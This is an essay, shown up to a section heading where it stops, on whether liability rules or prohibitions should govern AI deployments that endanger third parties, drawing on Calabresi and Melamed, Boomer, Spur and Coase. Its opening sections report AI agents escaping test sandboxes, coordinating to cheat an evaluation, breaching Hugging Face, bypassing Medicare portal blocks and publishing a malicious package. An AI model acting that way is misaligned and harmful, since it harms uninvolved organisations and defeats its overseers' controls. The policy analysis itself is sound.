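# Liability rules versus prohibition for AI deployments that put third parties at risk

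## Third parties, AI deployments and the remedies law offers

A company that runs a powerful AI system can harm people who have no dealings with it. The law can broadly respond with a liability rule, which lets the company run the system but makes it pay for any resulting harm, or with a prohibition, which bars the company from running it, either permanently or until someone with the authority to consent does so. Courts and legislatures have long faced this choice over dynamite, factories and dangerous animals. It became pressing for AI in 2026, after systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

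### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps by itself, running code and using the internet. These agents ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had not meant them to attack anyone outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no route to the open internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

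Starting on 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Over the next three days agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production workers (the units that process datasets for the site) and gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

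OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found one another on the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour with the evaluation organisation METR. Writing for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) gives the same counts and describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' larger joint effort to cheat on the test.

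The agents took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with tests of this kind. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and said it had rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and worked through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The disclosure gives no figure for the cost, but much of it must have been staff time and precautions, and some fell on users who will never seek compensation.

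Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this. OpenAI was one of its customers, but having an account to use a service does not give a customer permission to test break-ins on the supplier. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that they were its own. The two companies have cooperated since, and Hugging Face's chief executive has thanked OpenAI for it, but that does not mean Hugging Face had consented to the risk.

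### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website three weeks earlier had been assigned to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June, local time (other reports say 18 June). After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks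 Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the intrusion may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company carried out after OpenAI's announcement. In six of those runs, a Claude model got into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry,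 where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company about which the model had no prior information, and the model used the credentials it collected there to go further into that company's infrastructure.

These are the best documented of a larger number of cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

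### Third parties, deployments and externalities

A third party is someone who is exposed to a system's risks, is not its developer, operator or user, and has agreed to nothing. Hugging Face, the Australian government and the security company are all third parties, as is the Hugging Face user whose private file the agents copied. A third party can also be harmed without a break-in at a large organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's digital intelligence agency, discusses an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not approved that step, and the assistant could not reverse it.

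Deployment here means any running of a trained model that can affect the world. Developers often use the word only for a release to customers, which would exclude the break-ins, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The narrower definition makes little sense from the victim's side, since a test that reaches outside systems can do whatever a product can do. Such a test may well be more dangerous than the finished product, because both companies had removed, for testing, safeguards that they attach to their public models.

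Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person whose decision produces it. The usual example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' laundry. A developer deciding how tightly to seal a sandbox faces a similar situation. Tighter controls take money and time, and part of their benefit goes to strangers. After the attack, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Unless a developer must answer for strangers' losses, it has a reason to spend less on protection than it would if the losses were its own. That reason is weaker because an incident also harms the developer. OpenAI had to rebuild systems and shut down a research model, and Information Age reports that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing records for further incidents. But that spending depends on what OpenAI itself has to lose, which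 need not match what Hugging Face or anyone else lost.

A contract can often deal with the problem between a developer and its customers, because a customer who dislikes the terms can ask for better ones, pay less or go elsewhere. However, a contract binds only the parties who enter into it. Anthropic and Irregular can agree which of them pays for a misconfigured test, but that agreement does not reduce what the security company may claim. Similarly, the gym customer had presumably accepted the gym's conditions, but that did not give the customer a contract with the assistant's user or the company that built the assistant.

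The developers also could not easily have obtained agreement beforehand. Nobody knew which 15 systems would download the package. In the third of Anthropic's incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found one it could break into. To get everyone's agreement, a developer would have had to negotiate with an open-ended list of strangers about an event it did not expect.

A third party can refuse access in advance by putting up a password or a block, as the Medicare portal did. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the blocks told the agent "no" and the agent found a way around them. Such a refusal protects a third party only as far as technology or law enforces it.

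### What courts and regulators can do

Tort law lets a person sue over a wrongful injury even without a contract with whoever caused it. The usual remedy is damages, money that the court orders the wrongdoer to pay. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. For example, a driver who dents a parked car owes its owner the cost of the repair. In some cases a court adds punitive damages to punish or deter.

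A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A family whose walls crack whenever a nearby quarry blasts may want money for repairs, but it may prefer that a judge order the quarry to stop. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing new models unless an outside group has approved its safety measures.

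Courts hold defendants liable for damages on two main grounds, which differ in what the victim must prove. Under negligence, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed so large a car. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Someone who blasts with dynamite must compensate a passer-by hit by the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger must compensate a neighbour it bites, whatever precautions they took. Weil thinks courts should also apply strict liability to the most advanced AI systems.

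A negligence claim over the July attack would depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI writes that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A plaintiff would call that careless. OpenAI could reply that the signs look clearer with hindsight, and that the flaw the agents used on 8 July had been unknown. When a model does something harmful for the first time, it is harder for a victim to prove that the company could have foreseen it. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Indian Express, warns of "victims without perpetrators".

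Regulation differs from all of these because a legislature or public agency sets rules for an activity in advance, and the rules bind whether or not anyone has been harmed. For example, the state tests drivers before it licenses them to drive alone.

Under tort law, by contrast, a victim usually has to come forward, and so must first learn of the harm. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached when it published its findings had noticed nothing. An OpenAI executive agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare intrusion might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email. A duty to pay for harm does little to restrain a developer whose victims do not know they were harmed, so its effect depends heavily on someone reporting what happened.

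### Payment after harm, or a ban before it

Society must decide when to accept payment after harm and when to forbid the act. Politicians were already disputing a version of this question within three months of the attack. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to pay for harm from faulty products, as other manufacturers do, while the White House and the industry preferred voluntary commitments.

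Banning risky tests and requiring payment for the harm they cause both have drawbacks, as ExploitGym illustrates. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. A ban on every test that might conceivably leak would protect the next Hugging Face from the test, but could expose it later to a model whose abilities nobody had measured. Requiring payment instead allows testing to continue, but a company that never agreed to the risk learns of it from its intrusion alarms and receives money, if it receives any, for an injury it would have refused at the outset. The law can also forbid an act until the person at risk consents, until a public body gives permission, or without exception. Lawyers and economists sort these possibilities into property rules, liability rules and inalienability rules.

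Whether liability is enough may depend on the size of the possible harm. A lost place in a gym class and a week of forensic work are both limited harms. Someone can estimate the loss, the company responsible can afford it, and the victim is still there to collect. Weil points out that none of this holds for the worst outcomes that some experts fear from AI, and calls these risks uninsurable. If a system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm grew. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts or humanity, no lawsuit would be possible.

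An activity that causes a small harm might have caused a much larger one. On 13 July agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to it. The change never reached a release, but if it had, it could have spread to developers who rely on the platform and had never heard of ExploitGym. That would still have fallen far short of Weil's catastrophe. The harm stayed small largely because the agents were after test answers and Hugging Face's defenders stopped them after OpenAI's own barriers had failed. Whoever chooses between payment and prohibition has to choose for the activity as a whole, before knowing how any particular run will end.

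## Property rules, liability rules and bans

The usual terms for the choice between payment and prohibition come from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). The article treated property law and tort law, which lawyers had mostly kept apart, as answers to one problem. According to Rose, in *The shadow of 'The Cathedral'*, lawyers now refer to the article by its authors' names, which have become shorthand for the distinction between property rules and liability rules.

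When two people want things that cannot both happen, the state has to favour one of them, because if it stays out the stronger side wins anyway. For example, a factory owner wants to burn cheap coal and the people next door want clean air. Calabresi and Melamed call what the favoured side receives an entitlement, which here might be a freedom to pollute or a right to be free of pollution. On their account, leaving a loss where it falls is also a choice. When a court makes an accident victim bear the loss, the state has entitled the driver to cause it without paying, and will step in if the victim's friends try to collect the money by force. Similarly, if Hugging Face could recover nothing for the July break-in, the law would have entitled OpenAI to impose that risk on it, even though no legislature had voted to do so.

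The state must then decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay a price set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would never have sold for so little. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not give up the entitlement, even to a willing buyer.

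Most entitlements come under more than one of these rules, depending on how someone tries to take them. A homeowner can refuse a private buyer, but the government can take the house for a public project if it pays the assessed value. A sale the owner agreed to while drunk is invalid. The law may likewise forbid people to sell a kidney and still compensate someone who loses one in a car crash. A ban and a duty to pay are therefore compatible. If a legislature banned a type of AI test and a company ran it anyway, the ban would not prevent victims from claiming damages.

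### Four rules for a polluter and for an AI developer

Either side can hold the entitlement, and either a property rule or a liability rule can protect it, so there are four combinations. Lawyers already knew three of them from pollution cases, and Calabresi and Melamed found the fourth by noticing the gap in their own scheme. The last column below restates each rule for an AI developer.

| Rule | Holder and protection | A factory and its neighbours | An AI developer and third parties |
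|---|---|---|---|
| One | Neighbours or third parties, under a property rule | The factory may not pollute unless the neighbours agree | The developer may not run the system unless the people it would put at risk agree |
| Two | Neighbours or third parties, under a liability rule | The factory may pollute but must pay damages that a court sets | The developer may run the system but must pay damages that a court sets |
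| Three | Factory or developer, under a property rule | The factory may pollute, and the neighbours can stop it only by paying what it asks | The developer may run the system and owes nothing, and third parties can stop it only by paying what it asks |
| Four | Factory or developer, under a liability rule | The neighbours may stop the factory but must pay it compensation that a public body sets | Third parties may stop the system but must pay the developer compensation that a public body sets |

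The analogy is imperfect because smoke arrives every day, whereas an AI developer mostly imposes a chance of harm. Under rule two, the developer would normally pay nothing until something went wrong. Under rule one, third parties would have to object before they were injured.

The law comes close to rule three whenever a victim has to prove negligence. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm it still causes, so it holds the entitlement with respect to that harm. A careless developer has to pay, as under rule two. Strict liability would put careful developers under rule two as well.

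Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law treats a careless driver differently from a thief. A driver cannot know beforehand whom she will hit, so if every potential victim had a veto, hardly anyone could drive. A thief could have made the owner an offer, because he knows what he will take and from whom. OpenAI was closer to the driver when it launched ExploitGym, since it had no particular reason to ask Hugging Face for permission. A developer that aimed an agent at a named company's servers would be like the thief, and so, arguably, would one that learned of an attack in progress and let it continue. Polluters fall in between, because they know what they will emit and often whom it will reach, but may have too many neighbours to bargain with.

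### A cement plant and a cattle feedlot

The best-known example of a court moving from rule one to rule two is *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, a case about a large cement plant near Albany, New York. Dirt, smoke and vibration from the plant had damaged nearby properties, and the trial court found a nuisance, meaning an unlawful interference with the neighbours' use of their land. Under settled New York law, neighbours who proved substantial damage from a nuisance could have it stopped. Bergan (1970), writing for the majority of the state's highest court, acknowledged how strictly judges had applied that law. Damage of $100 a year had once been enough to justify an injunction against a pulp mill that represented more than $1 million of investment.

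The trial court put the total permanent damage to the plaintiffs' properties at $185,000, about 0.4 per cent of the more than $45 million the company had invested in the plant. The plant employed over 300 people, and the court was unwilling to close it. It ordered an injunction that would lapse once the company paid each plaintiff permanent damages, which would cover future harm and bind later buyers of the land. Although the order was an injunction, Calabresi and Melamed class it as a liability rule, because the court set the price and the plaintiffs could not refuse it.

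The plaintiffs lost bargaining power when they lost their veto, because an unconditional injunction would have let them hold out for part of the plant's value to its owner, which was many times their own loss. Bergan recognised that the threat of closure would press the company to settle. Most of the claims later settled anyway, after what the New York trial court called "lengthy and patient negotiations" in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1972), leaving one for the judge to value. But by then both sides knew that a judge would set the amount if they failed to agree.

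Judge Jasen dissented, accusing the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He would have ordered the company to stop the dust within 18 months or face an injunction. He thought a company that had paid once for all future harm would have no reason to reduce it. He also argued that the state constitution allows the taking of private property only for public use, whereas this plant polluted for its owner's profit. The company had known about its neighbours when it started production in 1962. Bergan answered that one plant could not make the cement industry invent better dust control in 18 months, and that the prospect of paying permanent damages would encourage research. A law review comment on the case was titled *Judicially Licensed Pollution*, echoing Jasen's charge.

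Jasen's point about incentives applies to a single payment that covers all future harm. A developer that had to pay again after each incident would still have a reason to prevent the next one. A court could hardly calculate a single payment for a frontier AI system. The court in Boomer could do so because the dust was steady and its effect on the value of the land could be estimated. Jasen's objection to private taking is harder to answer in the AI case, since a company that pays for break-ins afterwards has still used other people's property for its own purposes without asking. He also noted that the dust endangered the health of the general public. The judgment compensated only the seven plaintiffs, although Bergan left public health agencies free to act for everyone else.

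In *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), decided by the Arizona Supreme Court, a developer sued over a nuisance from a cattle feedlot that was there before his new town. Farmers had been fattening cattle on the site, west of Phoenix, since 1956. In 1959 the developer, Del Webb, began planning Sun City nearby and bought some 20,000 acres of farmland for $15 million, well below the price of land closer to Phoenix. The feedlot grew from 35 acres to 114 as Sun City spread towards it. By the time Webb sued, Spur was feeding between 20,000 and 30,000 cattle. Spur managed the feedlot well, but 30,000 cattle produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day, and Webb complained that flies and smell had made more than 1,300 lots unfit to sell for housing.

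The court closed the feedlot permanently but made Webb pay the reasonable cost of moving it or shutting it down. According to ELR's *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972), a law reporter's summary of the ruling, Webb owed this because it had brought a population, "with foresight", into an agricultural area. This remedy is rule four in Calabresi and Melamed's article, which appeared a month after the court's March 1972 decision.

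Calabresi and Melamed thought that courts were poorly suited to using rule four. If thousands of neighbours benefit when a factory closes, a judge has to work out how much each one gains and make the unwilling ones pay their share. If only volunteers pay, everyone else benefits for free. This difficulty did not arise in Spur because a single company asked for the closure and could afford to pay for it.

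Nobody is in Webb's position with a frontier AI system. Realistically, only a government could buy out the developer, using taxes. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that a government might do this with a supersonic plane, stopping its construction and compensating those who lose by the decision. Their main argument for rule four, however, depends on who would be paying whom. They imagine a factory that employs poor workers and pollutes a very wealthy part of town, so it seems fair for the homeowners to pay for cleaner coal. With AI, taxpayers would be paying a large technology company to stop putting them at risk. Spur could also argue that it was there first, but the Medicare portal and Hugging Face's servers were there before OpenAI's agents, so that argument would help them and not OpenAI.

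### What "prohibition" can mean

People use "prohibition" to mean an injunction, a flat ban, a licensing requirement or a criminal penalty, but these do not all protect third parties in the same way.

An ordinary injunction against a polluting neighbour is a property rule, because the person who wins it can sell it. The pollution stops only for as long as the winner prefers clean air to the money on offer. A sale is harder to arrange when many people hold the right. Calabresi and Melamed consider a factory with 10,000 neighbours, any of whom can refuse to sell or demand an exorbitant price. The injunction will probably stand, even if polluting is worth more to the factory than clean air is to all the neighbours together. If each of the millions of people an AI system put at risk could enforce an injunction against it, the injunction would in practice be a ban.

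A flat ban is an inalienability rule, because the developer cannot lift it by getting consent from the people at risk. Calabresi and Melamed's main reason for such rules is that a bargain can hurt people outside it, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours suffer. They argue that if the harm is so large that no buyer would pay for it, the law should bar the sale rather than waste resources working out a price. They also point to harms that nobody can value in an acceptably objective way, and to future generations, who may inherit a dangerous environment they cannot restore. All three reasons could apply to an AI system dangerous enough to threaten people far beyond those who agreed to it. An inalienability rule can also be partial. Calabresi and Melamed think a general ban on pollution unrealistic but accept fixed limits on it, and a legislature could similarly forbid particular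 AI tests while allowing others.

A licensing requirement, or prior approval, fits neither category neatly. It resembles a property rule in that the developer has to wait for permission, but the permission comes from an agency that will not bear the harm and normally decides on safety grounds rather than selling its approval. The people at risk cannot waive the requirement, so before approval their protection looks inalienable. After approval they can no longer object. They are then under rule two if they can still claim damages, or rule three if the licence also shields the developer from lawsuits. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction against OpenAI that would work much like a licence, since it would lift once an outside group gave its approval.

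Criminal penalties are one way to enforce property rules. Calabresi and Melamed argue that if a thief only had to pay for what he stole, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking what they wanted and paying a price set by the court, which is only an estimate of what the thing was worth to its owner. The law therefore adds a further penalty so that would-be thieves bargain or go without.

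Criminal penalties can support either a property rule or an inalienability rule. A company may hire a security firm to attack its servers, but anyone who attacks them without permission generally commits a crime. The penalty supports a property rule because it protects the company's right to give or refuse permission. Where the law punishes the sale of a kidney, the penalty supports an inalienability rule because the consent of buyer and seller is no defence.

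### Who could consent for millions of people

Rule one works only if someone has the authority to consent. In Boomer, the seven plaintiffs would have had that authority. An AI developer often cannot identify everyone it would need to ask, as in Anthropic's tests, and even if it could, all of them would have to agree.

A representative could negotiate for the whole group, but their interests may differ from the group's. The Arizona court noted that the residents of Sun City were not represented in the feedlot case. Both they and Webb wanted the smell gone, but Webb's concern was selling houses. If Spur had paid Webb enough to drop the case, the residents would still have had to live with the smell and the flies. A platform company is in a similar position with its users. Hugging Face could invite a developer to test its defences, but it is much less clear that it could accept, on a user's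 behalf, the risk that an agent would copy that user's private files.

The obvious representative of a whole population is its government. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a public body that pays a polluter to stop and charges the people who benefit. The polluter has agreed to the deal, but individual residents may not have agreed to the price or to the amount of pollution that remains. A government that approved a risky AI system would similarly be deciding for its citizens, and those who voted against it would bear the risk too. Its approval would be better described as a collective decision than as millions of individual consents.

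A ban can also be understood as a right that the public holds jointly and can give up by changing the law. Calabresi and Melamed observe that changing the law is so difficult in practice that the right is virtually inalienable. A legislature also cannot consent on behalf of other countries. An American licence for OpenAI's agents would not have amounted to consent from Australia, whose Medicare portal one of them entered. Nor can a legislature obtain consent from future generations, although they could bear most of an irreversible harm.

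### Why a fine differs from a price

A damages award and a fine both cost a company money, but they are not equivalent. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes between a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, and a sanction, which the law imposes for doing something it forbids. According to a summary of the article in *Readings of Particular Interest* (1985), a round-up of research in the journal *Regulation*, people respond to the two differently because a price rises gradually as they do more of something, while a sanction makes the cost jump as soon as they break the law.

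Suppose a regulator wants to limit how long AI agents have live internet access during security tests. It could charge the developer $10,000 an hour. The developer would continue until another hour was worth less than $10,000 to it, and raising the charge to $12,000 would cut some hours. Alternatively, the regulator could forbid more than ten hours and impose a $50 million penalty for going over. Nearly every developer would stop at ten hours. Raising the penalty to $60 million would make little difference, but lowering the limit to eight hours would make almost all of them stop sooner.

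Cooter concluded that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people should do but cannot measure the harm in each case. Both situations occur with AI. A court can add up the cost of rebuilding servers after a break-in, which suggests a price. A regulator may be confident that test agents should have no route to the open internet but unable to measure the harm from each possible escape, which suggests a sanction. With a new kind of system, officials may know neither the harm nor the right level of activity, and Cooter's test is of little use.

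It can be hard to tell whether a law imposes a price or a sanction. Cooter suggested looking at what the amount depends on. A price usually rises with the harm and does not depend on the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on the state of mind and may not vary with the harm. He classed strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction, whereas Calabresi and Melamed's scheme counts damages for negligence as a liability rule. The two views are compatible. A negligent developer pays compensation, as under any liability rule, but only because it fell below a required standard of care. Its costs therefore jump at that standard, as they would under a sanction.

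Calabresi and Melamed treat effluent fees, which polluters pay for what they discharge, as another version of rule two because a public body still sets the price. The classification therefore does not depend on who receives the money either.

A fine can also turn into a price if it is too low. Suppose a law bans an AI test and sets the fine at $1 million. If the test is worth $5 million to a company that cares only about money, the company will run it and pay the fine. Although the test is still illegal, the company has in effect bought permission for $1 million, and the victims receive nothing unless they can also sue. A larger fine may not be enough if the company expects to escape detection. With a one in ten chance of being caught, a $40 million fine has an expected cost of $4 million, which is still less than the test is worth to the company.

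## The economic argument for payment instead of permission

The economic case for liability rules is that letting a company buy permission, as it can when a fine is too low, may be good if the price covers the harm. A developer that must pay for all the harm its system does will run it only if it expects to gain more than other people lose. The developer doesn't need permission from the people at risk, and no official has to judge whether the system is worth running.

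The argument depends on four premises:

- Some deployments are worth more than the harm they do.
- The developer knows what a deployment is worth to it better than a court or an agency does.
- The developer cannot bargain with everyone its system puts at risk.
- The damages it expects to pay roughly equal the harm it expects to cause.

If all four hold, payment is more efficient than a ban, which would also stop worthwhile deployments. It is also more efficient than a rule under which the developer owes nothing, which would let wasteful deployments go ahead. Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, call an outcome efficient if it gets the most value out of whatever the parties are fighting over, measured by what people would pay for it. They treat justice as a separate aim that may override efficiency.

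Most people would agree that some AI deployments are worth more than the harm they do. A hazardous security test, for example, may prevent more damage than it risks. But it can be hard to tell which deployments those are, because what people would pay to keep something often differs from what they would accept to give it up. Suppose a user of an online platform would pay at most $50 to keep a private file from a developer but would demand $5,000 to hand it over, and the developer would pay $1,000 for it. Whoever starts with the right to the file would keep it, because neither would offer the other enough to buy it. Krier and Schwab point out that in such cases nobody can say who values the thing more. This problem is small for a rebuilt server, which has a market price, and much larger for privacy or health.

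### Bargaining with one neighbour or a million

Before 1960, most economists who wrote about factory smoke followed Arthur Pigou and tended to conclude that the factory should pay for the damage. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that they had misunderstood the problem, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory's owner. He thought the legal question should be which of the two harms is worth avoiding.

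If the two sides can bargain easily, they may settle that question themselves, and the law then affects only who pays whom. Suppose a test is worth $70 million to a developer and puts only one company at risk, a hosting platform that expects to lose $40 million. If the platform can forbid the test, the developer can offer it $50 million for permission, and both come out ahead. If the developer is free to run the test, the platform would pay at most $40 million to stop it, which is not enough. The test goes ahead either way. If it were worth only $20 million, it would not go ahead under either rule, because the developer would not pay the $40 million needed for permission, and the platform would pay the developer more than $20 million to cancel it.

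Economists call this result the Coase theorem. According to Medema's *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020), Coase never meant to offer a theorem, and his bargaining examples were "little more than a convenient fiction" for exposing the errors of the Pigouvian tradition. Real bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating a deal and enforcing it.

Those costs are overwhelming when the same $40 million of expected harm falls on a million people, at $40 each. If the test is worth $70 million to the developer, it could pay everyone $40 and keep $30 million. But that is only $30 per person, so if finding each person, explaining the test and recording an answer costs more than that, the developer gains nothing. Holdouts are also a problem, as with the factory's 10,000 neighbours. The last person to sign could demand nearly the whole $30 million, so everyone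 has a reason to wait. Even if each person had only a one in 100,000 chance of refusing at any price, independently of the others, the chance that all million agreed would be about one in 22,000.

Letting the developer go ahead unless the public pays it to stop works no better. If the test is worth $20 million to the developer, the million people could stop it for a little over $20 each, about half of what each expects to lose. But anyone who does not pay is still protected if enough others do, so many will not pay, and the test goes ahead even though it does more harm than good. When bargaining fails under either rule, the initial legal rule determines the outcome. Calabresi and Melamed therefore favoured liability rules where bargaining is hard. Rose notes that later writers have constantly repeated this advice.

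The economic argument for payment instead of permission assumes that bargaining is impossible, which is true for most AI deployments. But when a developer knows in advance whose property it wants, as a thief does, it can ask the owner, and the argument does not justify failing to do so.

### Kaplow and Shavell's result

In *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) asked why the law usually protects people from pollution and car accidents with liability rules but protects their possessions with property rules. They found that liability rules do better for some important kinds of harm, even if the court has limited information about the harm. In the simplest version of their argument, nobody can bargain, and the court sets damages at the average harm.

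An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a deployment's benefit to its developer, *b*, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million, and the expected harm to third parties is $40 million. The developer knows *b*, but the court knows only its range.

Under a ban, nothing happens, so the net gain is 0.

Under a free pass, the developer always goes ahead. The average benefit is 50, so the average net gain is 50 − 40 = 10.

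Under full liability, the developer expects to pay 40 and goes ahead only if *b* is above 40, which happens 60 per cent of the time. In those cases *b* lies between 40 and 100 and averages 70, so the average net gain per deployment is 70 − 40 = 30. Over all cases, the average is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Full liability beats the free pass by 8 because it removes the deployments that do more harm than good. In the 40 per cent of cases where *b* is below 40, it averages 20, and going ahead would lose 20 on average. Avoiding those losses saves 0.4 × 20 = 8. In general, if *h* is the expected harm and E means the average over all cases,

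E[max(*b* − *h*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*b*] − *h*, 0).

The left side is the gain when the developer decides case by case, and the right side is the most the court could achieve by applying a single decision to all cases. A developer that pays for the expected harm can always follow the better of the two fixed rules, so it never does worse than either.

The court does not need to know the harm in each case. Suppose harm varies evenly between 0 and 80 and is unrelated to *b*. If the court charges the average of 40 every time, the gain is still 18. If everyone knew the exact harm beforehand, the gain would be about 20.7, so not knowing it reduces the gain by less than 3. Moderate errors in estimating the average also reduce the gain only slightly. If the developer expects to pay *d* when the true average is 40, the gain is 18 − (*d* − 40)²/200, which is 17.5 for damages of 30 or 50.

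Liability also gives a developer that pays for harm a reason to make the system safer, an advantage the model leaves out. But the model assumes strict liability, since under negligence a careful developer would decide as if it did not have to pay for harm. The model also counts only the developer's own benefit, although other people may gain from the system.

The developer gets the whole gain of 18. Third parties lose 40 whenever the system runs and get 40 back on average, so they are no better off than under a ban. Efficiency alone gives them no reason to accept that arrangement.

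A regulator could also come close to the same result with much less information than the developer has. If it could tell only whether *b* was above or below 50, and licensed the deployments above 50, the gain would be 0.5 × (75 − 40) = 17.5. But the regulator would have to rely largely on what developers told it, and every developer would claim that *b* was above 50. Under a liability rule, a developer would gain nothing by exaggerating *b*.

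### Who knows what about the harm

The premise that developers know more than courts is true of benefits. OpenAI knows what a test is worth to it, which a judge could not easily find out. But developers know much less about harm than about benefits. According to *Optimal Liability When the Injurer's Information About the Victim's Loss is Imperfect* (Polinsky 1987), the standard result that full damages make people behave properly holds only if they know the victim's loss before they act. In the model, a developer that expects harm of 10 when the true figure is 40 will go ahead whenever *b* is above 10, even if it later pays for all the harm. This mistake lowers the average gain from 18 to 13.5. Developers of frontier AI seem likely to make this kind of mistake, because new systems have no accident record.

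Courts also have information problems. Krier and Schwab argue that Calabresi and Melamed's four rules work well only if the judge has very good information or the parties can bargain easily. They think neither is true in realistic cases, and complain that later writers turned a tentative analysis into simplistic conventional wisdom. When an AI deployment exposes a million strangers to risk, a court may find it as hard to assess the harm to them as the developer would find it to bargain with them.

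Kaplow and Shavell have a good reply for random errors, since a court that sets damages too high in one case and too low in the next still gets them about right on average. A court that hears the case after the harm can also look at the actual bills instead of predicting them. The developer still has to predict the harm, but it probably knows more about its own system than any outsider does. This reply does not help if courts consistently set damages too low.

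### Bargaining around the court's price

Lawyers had generally assumed that property rules work better when bargaining is easy. In *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995), Ayres and Talley argued that liability rules might help even then, because they can make people more honest about what they want.

Suppose neither the developer nor the single hosting platform from the earlier example knows how much the other stands to gain or lose. If the platform has a veto, it has a reason to exaggerate its loss and the developer has a reason to play down its benefit, so they may fail to reach a deal that would help both. If the developer may instead go ahead by paying damages of 40, a platform that would lose 70 wants to pay the developer to stay away, while one that would lose only 10 wants to sell permission for, say, 25, in case the developer would not pay 40. The platform can no longer gain simply by exaggerating,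 because claiming a high loss suggests it would pay to keep the developer away, and the developer will ask for more. The developer can therefore learn something about the platform's true loss from its offer.

In a later reply to Kaplow and Shavell, Ayres and Talley distinguished this advantage, which comes from better bargaining, from the one a liability rule has when no one bargains and the developer just pays. *Legal Entitlements as Auctions* extends the idea by letting each side take the entitlement back at successively higher prices, much like bidders in an auction.

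A million strangers could not take part in such an auction, so none of this is much use to them. It might matter between a developer and a large platform, but the platform that would lose 70 would protect itself by paying the developer not to break in. Once it had paid one developer, others could make the same threat. A veto would spare the platform those payments, which is a good reason to prefer a property rule for deliberate intrusions, even if bargaining under that rule sometimes fails.

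### When damages fall short of the harm

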